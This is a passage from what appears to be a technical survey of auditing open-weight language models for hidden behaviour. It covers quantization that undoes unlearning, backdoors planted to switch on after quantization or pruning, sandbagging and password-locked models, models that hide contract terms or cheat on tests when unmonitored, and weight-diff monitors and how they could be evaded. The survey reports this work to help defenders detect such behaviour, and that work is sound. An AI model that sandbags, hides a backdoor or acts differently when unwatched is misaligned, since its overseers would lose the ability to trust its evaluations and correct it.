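| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO with a KL penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

The KL penalty keeps the model's predictions on retained text close to the original's. At full precision, both methods that use it scored about the same as the model retrained without the novels, so by this measure the unlearning looked perfect. At 4 bits, gradient ascent with the penalty reached 75.6, which is 89% of the quantized original's score. The retrained model did not improve when quantized, so the unlearned weights must still have contained the text before quantization.

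Zhang and colleagues found that models treated with unlearning methods that try to preserve their abilities retained, on average, 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget before 4-bit quantization and 83% after it. More elaborate 4-bit methods, which use sample text to adjust the rounding, gave much the same results on news articles. Gradient ascent without a retain set scored zero at every precision, but only because it had wrecked the model.

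Rounding to 8 bits made little difference in these experiments, so the return of R1 1776's censorship at 8 bits is more surprising. That return fits the guess that the mechanism is fragile somewhat better than the guess that rounding erased the edit, unless Perplexity's changes were unusually small.

Researchers have since looked for unlearning methods whose effects survive rounding. Zhang and colleagues tried a higher learning rate on the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted text. With this change, the score for gradient ascent with a KL penalty stayed near 16 at both precisions. But the results depended heavily on the settings, and one treated model's score on a test of factual questions fell to zero.

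Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, applied six existing methods for making a model forget to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested its knowledge of hazardous biology. The changes to individual weights were 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest interval of NF4, a common 4-bit format with unevenly spaced values. Where a method had made the model forget, the model regained up to about seven percentage points of accuracy after quantization. The Harry Potter text recovered far more, though a multiple-choice test and a test of word-for-word recall are hard to compare. The methods whose effects survived quantization had mostly done very little, lowering accuracy on the forbidden questions by an average of 1.6 points over a larger set of experiments.

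Sadhu and colleagues conclude that changes this small round to zero. By the argument above, this is true of most weights but not all, which may partly explain why the recovery they measured was incomplete. Their method concentrates the edit on a few layers and then enlarges every change smaller than NF4's narrowest interval. With this method, accuracy on the forbidden questions fell another four points after quantization instead of rising. They claim to guarantee that every edited weight will round to a new value, which looks too strong because a change as large as the narrowest interval can still stay inside a wider one.

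Other recent methods also hold up reasonably well. After 4-bit quantization, the model in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) scored 0.87 for word-for-word recall of the books, almost the same as before. On news articles, its recall score rose by 4.69 points to 5.79, and its score for questions about their content rose by 9.43 points to 28.80. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits, although 4-bit rounding somewhat reduced the model's general ability. Mishra and Mehreen train the unlearned model's output scores to differ from the original's by a margin. They argue that this forces the weights across rounding boundaries, but many tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in output, so the margin alone doesn't guarantee that the weights cross those boundaries.

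If a behavior returns after quantization, the edit had not removed it. If the behavior stays absent, that is much weaker evidence of removal, since methods such as RMU could suppress knowledge strongly enough that rounding the weights doesn't bring it back.

Rounding can also erase small edits meant to remove a backdoor. If a company fine-tunes a model gently until the trigger stops working, and then rounds the model to 4 bits, the backdoor could work again. But rounding might help the company if the attacker planted the backdoor with small changes, since those could vanish too.

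### Models that misbehave only after a change

The old behavior returned by accident in these cases, but an attacker can also deliberately publish a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once a user quantizes it. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) demonstrated this with a model that wrote secure code 82.6% of the time as published and less than 3% of the time after a standard 8-bit conversion.

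In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) extended this to GGUF, the file format most people encounter when they run models on their own computers. They counted more than 70,000 shared models that use its main quantization methods, with over 100 million downloads. They tested three language models with nine GGUF settings. The quantized and full-precision versions differed by up to 88.7 percentage points for insecure code, 85.0 for inserting chosen content into answers and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests. A single published model can misbehave under all nine settings, so the attacker doesn't have to guess which one a user will choose.

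Volunteers often quantize popular models and upload the results. In this kind of attack, an honest volunteer could unknowingly spread a harmful model made from weights that had passed every test. The conversion replaces a trigger in the prompt, so even a thorough search for trigger words in the full-precision model would find nothing. After the conversion, the behavior appears without a secret word, and a tester who knows roughly what to look for should see it quickly.

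Pruning can have the same effect. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) planted hidden behaviors in five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which still scored about as well as ordinary models on standard benchmarks and safety tests. They then pruned the models with the three methods built into vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Most settings removed 20% or 50% of the weights. Depending on the planted behavior, the pruned models answered up to 95.7% of harmful requests, refused up to 98.7% of harmless ones, or inserted a chosen word into up to 99.5% of answers. A typical combination of model and setting would give lower rates. The defenses they discuss make such attacks harder but do not rule them out.

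Pruning a suspect model as a precaution can weaken an ordinary backdoor, but it can also activate a behavior that stays dormant until the model is pruned. The same is true of fine-tuning. Egashira and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which a user's fine-tuning triggered the malicious behavior. Clean fine-tuning also made a dormant backdoor usable in the agents that Hu and colleagues had poisoned during pretraining.

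In all of these demonstrations, the researchers altered the models themselves, so the results don't show how common such models are. They do show that a hostile publisher could release a model that behaves well at full precision but in almost any way after a conversion.

### Unlearning with a way back

A company can also sabotage the unlearning in an open-weight model while claiming to have removed dangerous knowledge. In *Forgetting to Forget*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) produced models that pass the usual tests for unlearning but recover the knowledge when a trigger appears in the prompt. The table shows word-for-word recall for the books and news articles, and accuracy on a four-option test for biology.

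| Material and method | Original, with trigger | Ordinary unlearning, with trigger | Compromised, no trigger | Compromised, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, NPO | 99.70 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 90.71 |
| Books, RMU | 99.70 | 6.21 | 10.87 | 67.33 |
| News, NPO | 56.23 | 25.57 | 0.82 | 40.69 |
| Biology, RMU | 65.62 | 31.55 | 31.58 | 58.13 |
| Biology, NPO | 65.62 | 26.53 | 29.07 | 38.65 |

The trigger did not restore the knowledge after ordinary unlearning, so the compromised training must have made it work. How much the trigger restored varied a lot; with NPO, it restored most of the books but only about a quarter of the lost accuracy in biology. General ability scores stayed close to those after ordinary unlearning, so they would not have revealed the attack.

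Deeb and Roger's retraining test would probably detect the remaining knowledge, but it often finds some after honest unlearning too. A tester therefore couldn't tell from a positive result whether the publisher had cheated or had just used a method that doesn't work.

Shang and colleagues also tried changing how the compromised model attends to its prompt while it runs. With the trigger present, its recall of the books' exact text fell from 90.71 to 0.14. Its score on questions about the books fell only from 55.52 to 40.77, compared with 23.93 after ordinary unlearning. A tester who measured only exact recall would have thought the problem was solved. Shang and colleagues want publishers of unlearned models to test for recovery under different triggers and report the results. Such tests would catch careless publishers and some outside tampering, but a dishonest publisher would leave out the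 trigger that works.

### Which version an audit must test

Rager and colleagues recommend auditing the final deployed model, and the other results support this. If a company downloads a 16-bit model, fine-tunes it and then rounds it to 4 bits, it has had three different models and must test the third. It should test that model with the same software and settings its users will get. If it later changes the quantization, it has a fourth model and needs to test again. The company can confirm that it is running the model it tested by comparing the files' checksums, which are short codes that change when a file does.

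Tests of the earlier versions are still useful for comparison. Giving the same prompts to the 16-bit and 4-bit models takes little effort, and ordinary rounding should not turn a model that mostly writes secure code into one that almost never does. A large difference is therefore a reason to investigate, even when nobody has a trusted copy of the model. A small difference is weaker evidence that the two models behave alike, because the prompts may not trigger the behavior that changed.

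A publisher has a harder job than a company with one deployment, because it can't know what users will do with the weights. The two attack papers use nine GGUF settings and seven pruning settings, which give 16 altered versions of every model even without combining them, and users could fine-tune it in unlimited ways. The publisher can test and release its own quantized files, but its results don't apply to files made by others. Hugging Face lists 18 quantized and three fine-tuned versions of the 70B R1 1776, and a user can't assume that Perplexity's censorship score of 0.2 holds for any of them.

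## Disturbing or retraining a model to draw out what it withholds

Rounding R1 1776's weights exposed censorship that tests of the full-precision model had missed. A tester can also disturb a copy of a model on purpose, watch what changes and then discard the copy. The edit can damage the copy or suppress a behavior only briefly, as long as it shows something about the original.

This approach works best for detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately scores lower on a test than it could, for instance to pass a check for dangerous hacking skills. The tester has the right answers and can measure whether an edit raises the score. If the score jumps after an edit that could hardly have taught the model anything, the ability must already have been in the weights.

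Most experiments use password-locked models. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. This is a backdoor in reverse, since the trigger switches good performance on. They then measured how much of the hidden ability they could recover without the password.

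### Adding noise to the weights

The simplest disturbance is random noise. The tester replaces the weights θ with

θ′ = θ + σε,

where ε contains an independent random number for each weight, drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the noise. The tester raises σ in steps and measures accuracy at each one.

Let L be the loss on the right answers to the test. For small σ, the average loss over many draws of noise is roughly

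L(θ) + (σ²/2) × (the sum of the curvatures of L, one for each weight).

The slope of L doesn't affect the average change in L, because noise is as likely to move a weight up as down. If training has brought an honest model to a minimum of L, none of the curvatures is negative, so on average noise can only make the model worse. A sandbagging model was trained to minimize a different loss, which rewards wrong answers on tests. L may therefore curve downward around its weights, in which case noise improves the score.

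The argument shows only that an improvement is possible. Whether it happens depends on whether the noise first disrupts the ability or the mechanism that suppresses it. Suppose a model could score 80% but sandbags to 30%. If noise disables the suppression in half of the draws and lowers ability by 10 points in those draws, the average score rises to 50%. If the noise destroys the ability first, the score falls. An honest model's weights also rarely minimize its error on any particular test exactly, so a lucky draw can raise its score too.

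Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe earlier work in which noise sometimes raised the scores of sandbagging models but tended to lower those of honest ones. They tried a version of this on two models fine-tuned to sandbag, adding the noise through LoRA. For each task, they divided the best accuracy at any noise level by the accuracy without noise. This ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they were performing well. For models that were only prompted to underperform, it was typically about 2. Noise evidently disrupts prompted sandbagging much more easily than sandbagging trained into the weights.

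The difference between the ratios for sandbagged tasks (1.094) and honest ones (1.038) was statistically significant but of little practical use. Their standard deviations were 0.116 and 0.076, so if the ratios were normally distributed, a random sandbagged task would have a higher ratio than a random honest one only about 66% of the time. Taking the best of several results also inflates the ratio. If noise had no effect on a model with a true accuracy of 50%, and a tester tried ten noise levels with 100 fresh questions each, the best result would average about 58% by chance, for a ratio of 1.15. A tester therefore needs to run the same procedure on honest models before treating a small improvement as evidence of sandbagging.

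### Unlocking with a few demonstrations

Training a model on correct answers recovers hidden abilities much better than adding noise does. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion parameters to hide their abilities in coding, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration, repeated many times, was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so the training must have uncovered an ability the model already had.

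The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that these examples are less informative and easier to memorize than full solutions. A letter from A to D carries at most two bits, whereas a full solution shows the model a serious attempt hundreds of tokens long.

Training on demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, often even when the areas were locked with different passwords. But training on a subject that the lock had never covered was not very effective. Poor demonstrations also limited the result. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, outperformed it but often remained far below what they could do with the password.

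A tester who can't write good answers but can recognize them could use reinforcement learning. In one version, the model made 640 attempts per round, and the researchers trained it on the best 64. This depends on the model sometimes succeeding. If 1% of its attempts are right, a round contains about six good examples, but if only one in 10,000 is right, a round has a 94% chance of containing none, and the model then trains on wrong answers. In coding, reinforcement learning recovered most of the locked model's performance when the model it imitated was good enough. It did worse in mathematics, where the imitated model could hardly solve anything, and it recovered nothing from a model locked into writing random tokens.

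A model's score can also recover because training made it worse at following its system prompt. In *An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning*, a system prompt told OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to do badly only on olympiad mathematics. Training it on a weaker model's answers to other tasks restored its olympiad performance, mainly for this reason. The same training might have no effect on a model with the sandbagging in its weights.

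The locks in these experiments were probably easy to remove. In the pirate experiments, password-locking made a behavior easier to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues also found that tiny models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked after training. They did not try to make any of the locks resist fine-tuning, though a dishonest developer might.

### The UK sandbagging games

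In all of these experiments, the researchers knew which models were locked. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a blind test. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of similar size had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks. Each sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task when given its password. The red team could also train odd but harmless habits into any of the models to provoke false alarms.

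After a practice game with simpler models, the blue team had 160 person-hours to study the final five without training them, then another 80 in which it could train them. It could compare each model with a small, trusted Llama model, but not with the model the red team had started from. The table gives the blue team's stated probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
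|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged broadly by imitating a small Llama model | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking tasks with tools | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest small Llama model, padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. It wrongly accused all three honest models at first, and two of them at the end. It had even written that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. The team likely exaggerated its probabilities, since it had to put at least 90% on a sandbagger to win. With so few models and a single blue team, the game can't establish a general error rate, but it shows that a determined red team can beat competent auditors.

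Reading transcripts failed because Cedar made the same mistakes as a model that really is weaker. Yew seemed suspicious because the auditors expected a model with 73 billion parameters to do better. New system prompts raised some honest models' scores more than Cedar's. Probes for deception correctly gave high readings on Cedar, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

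Training on one correct demonstration from the task exposed Cedar. An analysis after the game found that it would also have raised Oak's score on the hacking tasks by about 35 points, but the blue team ran out of time to try it. Training on a different task worked only for Cedar, whose hacking score rose by 17 points after one demonstration of a science question. One demonstration from a set of reasoning problems raised Oak's score on those problems by 7 points but left its hacking score unchanged. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, another suggested way to draw out withheld abilities, mostly lowered their scores.

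### Reading a jump, or the lack of one

A large jump after very little training is strong evidence that a model had unused ability, but the ability may have been unused for innocent reasons. In the UK game, one demonstration raised honest Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, and the trusted Llama model gained as much on some reasoning problems. In tic-tac-toe, nearly every model reached about 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could copy the winning moves. Even Oak's 35-point gain overstates what it was withholding, since its password raised its score by only 13 points.

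A jump in performance after retraining is the most convincing evidence that a model was withholding ability when the jump is large, appears on problems unlike the training demonstration, and doesn't occur in honest models of similar ability. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it, and recommend training every model on the tasks in question before measuring its abilities. This is sensible advice for someone who only wants to know how capable a model is, but following it doesn't tell a buyer whether the maker was dishonest.

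If the score doesn't move, the model may be honest, or the tester may have used the wrong demonstration, too little training or an edit in the wrong place. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, show how much the place can matter. They changed the residual stream h at a single layer to

h′ = h + (t − vᵀh)v,

where v is the direction from the average sandbagging activation to the average honest one, and t is the average honest value along it. This resembles ablation, but it sets the component to its honest value instead of zero. Tan and colleagues argue that the edit works only after the last layer that writes the sandbagging signal and before the first layer that uses it to settle on an answer. Any earlier and later layers write the signal again; any later and the model has already chosen.

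At a well-chosen layer, the edit unlocked 28 of 33 sandbagging models, with a median recovery of 96% of the lost accuracy. But it failed at every layer of models that had also gone through circuit breaking, which changes the whole stream across many layers. Those models still had the ability, which Tan and colleagues recovered by feeding in stored attention data from a prompt with a password. An auditor who tried only the first edit would have found no improvement and might have cleared them. The first edit also requires examples of the model in both its honest and its sandbagging state, which an auditor without the password may not have.

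### From hidden ability to a planted goal

Testers usually have no score that should rise when noise exposes a planted goal. They can check the answers if noise makes a locked model solve more problems, but if it makes a purchasing assistant recommend a different supplier, they don't know whether the noise exposed a bias, removed one or just disrupted the choice.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to this case by training models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model gave hints about a secret word, and another answered on the assumption that the user was female. A second language model then tried to guess each secret. Adding noise to the trained models' activations did not significantly improve the guesses, even though the guessing model had been told what kind of secret to look for. Starting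 the trained models' answers for them, with words such as "My secret is:", worked much better.

Retraining can do more, provided the tester has some idea when the behavior would appear. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) considered models that pursue a hidden goal only when nobody seems to be watching. Telling such a model that monitoring is off may not work, because it may treat the message as part of a test. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the models on invented documents that made the message credible, such as descriptions of a company's monitoring system going down during upgrades. They then compared how often the models misbehaved with and without the message.

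| Model and misbehavior | Monitored, before | Monitored, after | Unmonitored, before | Unmonitored, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, hiding contract terms from a customer | 3% | 14% | 11% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, cheating on coding tests | 0% | 0% | 16% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, hiding contract terms from a customer | under 1% | under 1% | 9% | 33% |

The fine-tuning could make a model behave worse in general, so the relevant measure is the gap between the two conditions. For Kimi, the gap grew from 8 to 76 points. However, Kimi and DeepSeek had received their hidden goals in the prompt. Only the GPT-OSS model had its goal, seeking reward, in its weights, so it is the best stand-in for a tampered model, and it showed the smallest of these effects. The same procedure found nothing in the ordinary GPT-OSS-120B, and training on unrelated documents did not significantly increase misbehavior.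 These controls make it likely that the documents mostly exposed an existing tendency, though the researchers can't fully rule out that the documents created it.

Haroen and colleagues say that a null result doesn't show that a model has no hidden goal, since the documents may not have convinced it or the situation may not have been tempting enough. The method also depends on the behavior being sensitive to oversight. A backdoor triggered by a particular word, for example, would work the same whether or not the model had read about a broken monitoring system.

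Another approach is to train a model to report on itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave hundreds of copies of a Llama model different known behaviors, then trained one LoRA adapter that made each copy describe its own. They then attached it to models with behaviors it had not been trained on. On 56 models trained to hide a concerning behavior, an automated investigator with ten guesses per model identified the behavior 59% of the time using the adapter, compared with 53% using the next best tool.

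The tool did less well on a broad objective. One model had learned 52 separate habits that exploited biases in the system that scored its answers. With the adapter, it admitted to 16 of them, up from 2, but it never said that it was trying to get high scores. Cedar and Oak, the sandbaggers from the UK game, mentioned some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers. Models that had other hidden behaviors but weren't sandbagging mentioned it in 15.8% of theirs. Shenoy and colleagues report that the adapter often produces false reports of behaviors from its training, especially when they attach it to the original model.

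That last problem is serious for someone who distrusts a model's original developer. The adapter learns from modified copies of a starting model, and here the only one available is the suspect model. Shenoy and colleagues tried this with two models that already had a hidden behavior before the adapter's training began. The models described it in 8% and 10% of their answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the behavior was added afterwards. Without an adapter they never mentioned it, so the adapter did reveal a real behavior. But a tester who didn't already know the behavior would have had to distinguish it from the invented ones.

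## Comparing a model with trusted weights, and what a clean audit is worth

An introspection adapter, like many other tests, works poorly when the suspect model is the only one available, because the tester can't see how the model would have behaved if nobody had tampered with it. With reference weights from a trusted earlier version of the same model, the tester can subtract one set of weights from the other and study only what changed. Anthropic compares this with the "diff" tools that programmers use to review the 50 changed lines of a program instead of all million. The comparison is a little optimistic, because a programmer can read a changed line of code, while a changed weight is only a slightly different number, and full fine-tuning changes nearly all the weights.

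### The largest directions of a weight change

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, pick out the important changes with singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple parts and ranks them by size. Take a matrix W that writes to the residual stream, such as W_out, and let a be its input. The change is

ΔW = W_tuned − W_base,

so on the same input, the tuned layer adds ΔW·a to what the base layer wrote. The decomposition is

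ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The v's are perpendicular directions in the layer's input, the u's are perpendicular directions in the residual stream, and all of them have length one. The σ's are positive numbers in decreasing order. Multiplying by a gives

ΔW·a = σ₁(v₁ᵀa)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ᵀa)u₂ + …

Each part measures how far the input extends along v, multiplies this by σ and adds the result along u. A planted conditional can have this form. Suppose σ₁ = 5, and v₁ᵀa is 0 on ordinary prompts but 2 when the trigger appears. This part then adds nothing on ordinary prompts and 10 along u₁ on triggered ones. Testers would see no sign of the conditional in activations on ordinary prompts, but they can get u₁ by decomposing ΔW, without running the model. Ablation and steering needed examples of the behavior to find such a direction.

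Zhong and Raghunathan also looked for the trigger's effect in one backdoored model's activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. The analysis separated triggered prompts from the rest when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included only ten. A single direction from the weight change separated them cleanly.

The method keeps the 20 largest parts for each attention output matrix and each W_out, or 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model. It then runs ordinary conversations through the model and records the lowest and highest cosine between the activations and each u. If the cosine for any token of a new prompt falls outside the recorded range, the method raises an alarm and widens the range. The user can also project the direction out on that prompt alone.

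This rule limits false alarms. Suppose n ordinary prompts arrive in random order. Along any one direction, the last prompt has a 1/n chance of giving the lowest reading so far and the same chance of giving the highest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm on that prompt is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls to 1% only after 256,000 prompts, but it is loose because a strange prompt is often extreme along many directions at once.

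### How well the monitor works

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models that stop refusing requests when a prompt contains a trigger. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that raised an alarm, either before the model began its answer or by the time it had finished. Where there were several kinds of trigger, the table gives the range.

| How the backdoor was planted | Alarm before the answer | Alarm by the end | False alarms on ordinary chats |
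|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, five kinds of trigger | 27–100% | 67–100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Full training, three kinds of trigger | 38–82% | 56–99% | 1.0% |
| Poisoned human feedback | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |

Four of the five LoRA backdoors raised an alarm every time. The researchers missed the fifth in a third of cases. They think this happened because its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the chats used to set the normal ranges. Detection was much better when they repeated the test with different trigger words.

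Full training was harder to detect than LoRA, probably because a rank-64 LoRA can change a matrix along at most 64 directions, while full training can spread a change over thousands. Backdoors planted by full training also survived pirate training better. A defender who practices only on LoRA backdoors will therefore overestimate how well both removal and detection work.

Access to the base model is not enough to detect triggered prompts reliably. On the five models with poisoned feedback, the monitor caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts with false alarms held to 2%. A simpler method, which measures how far apart the two models' activations are, caught between 11.5% and 97.4%. BEAT, which only queries the model, caught at most 17%.

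If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, even a 1% false-alarm rate would give a company about 100 false alarms for every real one, so the company would need a quick way to check them. The monitor also detects a backdoor only when someone uses it, and a buyer would want to know sooner.

To examine a model before deployment, Zhong and Raghunathan looked at the ordinary conversations that gave the most extreme readings. In OLMo 7B, an open model with public training data, many of these conversations were about marketing strategy or asked for prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They traced both subjects to a dataset used to fine-tune OLMo, which is good evidence that the method finds real traces of training. They also report that Qwen 2.5 7B shows traces of Chinese ideology, but the evidence is thin. The Chinese word for socialism appeared in 15 of Qwen's extreme conversations,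 compared with 11 of OLMo's and 10 of Llama's. Being trained on a subject is also not the same as having a hidden agenda. And this kind of audit can't find a backdoor if none of the conversations contains its trigger.

The directions also support the view that unlearning often suppresses knowledge without removing it. Zhong and Raghunathan steered an RMU model along them and recovered 77% of its original performance on hazardous biology and 39% on cybersecurity, without using examples of either.

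They acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the method could evade it. One way to do this would leave a suspiciously large overall difference from the base model, but there may be other ways. A tester who keeps only 20 parts per matrix could also miss a small backdoor in a heavily retrained model, if ordinary training produced more than 20 larger changes.

### A few changed neurons

In its Lazarus demonstration, Microsoft planted a backdoor in an agent by changing fewer than ten neurons, a very different kind of weight change. According to Pogorelec, the researchers used neurons that rarely activate, and the altered agent behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in an attack. An attacker would need a way to change the stored weights, such as a compromised account or storage system, so a company's own models are exposed as well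 as downloaded ones.

Comparing a model's weights with the original's makes such edits easy to find, even when they are hard to notice in the model's behavior. Fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanting neurons makes large changes to a few weight vectors. If fine-tuning changed most neurons' weights by around 1% and a tamperer completely rewrote eight neurons, those eight would stand out in a list sorted by relative change. Microsoft therefore advises companies to check each version of a model against the base model it supposedly came from, before deploying it and whenever they update it.

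The AI agents that spotted Microsoft's own edits still needed the original weights for reliable detection. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) gives figures from a separate study in which agents could inspect and run a single checkpoint but had no original to compare it with. Of 114 checkpoints backdoored by editing a few neurons in the last layer, GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56%. Of 103 unedited public models, GPT-6 Astra flagged one and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged two.

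These are strong results for auditors without a reference, but all the edits were of one kind and in one place. Astra also gave no verdict on the other 102 unedited models, so it did not clear any of them. In a small pilot in the same paper, an auditor judging one model at a time flagged none of the 21 clean models, but detected only two of the 17 with backdoors. It often noticed the altered output but did not conclude that the model had a planted backdoor until it also had the trigger.

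### Blind audits

Shone and Dunlap tested whether reading a weight change helps an auditor work out what a model is hiding. They gave an AI auditor 68 LoRA adapters, 58 with hidden behaviors and ten controls. The auditor did not know which were which. It was right on 40% of the 58 from the models' outputs alone, 61% when it could also steer along the weight change, and 75% with neuron readings.

A neuron reading describes what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. An auditor can use these readings to understand a weight change because, as Shone and Dunlap argue, fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had from pretraining. If the largest changes are to neurons that respond to praise, for instance, the auditor knows to test for flattery.

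The rise from 61% to 75% is about eight adapters, so the benefit could easily be smaller or larger in a repeat. Ten controls are also too few to measure the false-alarm rate. An auditor that wrongly accused one clean model in five would still clear all ten about 11% of the time. Every behavior was in a LoRA adapter, so the weight changes were probably easier to read than those from full training.

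For an earlier test of human auditors, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams that didn't know the objective then audited the model. The three that could study its weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has the weights but usually not the training data, so their access falls between that of the two groups.

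Newer tools may make up for some of the missing data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the descriptions. AI auditors with these descriptions did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without its training data.

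Testing tools on one model can't show which ones work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses described the behavior.

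| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and continuing raw text from many generated openings | 58.0% |
| Chat, and having the model write the user's messages in many generated contexts | 53.2% |
| Chat, and many generated beginnings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, and summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, and steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

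The three best tools relied on a second model to generate varied prompts. When the auditor had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the auditor rarely used them well. For example, when it had to write the beginning of the audited model's answer, it often chose words that model would have produced anyway.

Steering toward honesty made audits worse because the steered models often admitted to misbehavior they didn't have, and the auditor followed these false leads.

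Five tools that read or steer the model's activations helped only with the easiest models, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. The tools raised the average success rate on those models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger training. Individual tools sometimes made a large difference. For one behavior, skepticism toward AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised the success rate from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, but generated beginnings for answers reached 15 in 16 on the same model.

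The auditor could also fail to understand the right evidence when the tools provided it. One model hardcoded the expected results of coding tests instead of solving the problems. Sparse autoencoders pointed to programming problems and their input formats, but the auditor asked generic questions about puzzles.

AuditBench's white-box tools did not compare the suspect model's weights with the original's, so its results don't contradict the gains in the neuron study. The success rates are not comparable because the models and conditions differed. Together, the two studies suggest that internal evidence helps most when it isolates what changed from the original model.

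A reference can also help with tests of behavior. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes how briefly fine-tuning a limited number of parameters makes hidden behaviors easier to notice. This method distinguished models with a hidden behavior from otherwise identical controls, and seven AuditBench models from the ordinary Qwen3-14B. Writing the start of the model's answers and having it speak as someone other than the assistant failed to distinguish the first group from its controls, even though related techniques did well in AuditBench. One likely reason is that an AuditBench auditor knows there is something to find and gets ten guesses.

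All 56 AuditBench models have a hidden behavior, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor accuses a clean model. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) rewarded an auditor for concerning findings, or for identifying a behavior planted in a model's instructions, and it learned to manufacture alarming results or state conclusions it hadn't established. They had to include models without planted behaviors in the training to keep false alarms low. Their best auditor, also based on Haiku 4.5, then scored above 99% on avoiding false alarms.

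### When the developer is the suspect

Comparison with reference weights only works if the reference is clean. Suppose honest training would have produced the weights W₀, the developer's hidden agenda changed them by B, and later fine-tuning changed them by F. Then

W_base = W₀ + B

W_tuned = W₀ + B + F

and the difference is F. The agenda is in both versions, so it cancels. A company can use this comparison to check whether an uploader on Hugging Face tampered with one of Alibaba's models, but not whether Alibaba did, because every earlier version also comes from Alibaba.

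Comparing a developer's chat model with its own pretrained model doesn't solve this, because the developer could have planted the agenda during pretraining. For example, a tester who examined the fine-tuning of Hu and colleagues' command-line agents would have found only harmless training.

Without a trusted version, a tester can decompose the suspect model's weights instead of their difference from trusted weights. Zhong and Raghunathan tried this, and detection ranged from perfect on some models to near random on others. A tester can also compare the suspect with unrelated models. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) does this by learning features from a panel of other models, subtracting the part of the suspect's activations that those features explain, and searching the remainder.

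To test this method, the researchers used small LoRA additions to give a Mistral model and a Qwen model three hidden objectives. One was to promote a fictional dessert brand, and another was to argue for Ptolemy's epicycles, an obsolete theory of planetary motion. Features in the leftover part were on average 5 to 22 times as active when the objective appeared as they were on control prompts. Suppressing these features stopped the behavior completely in both models.

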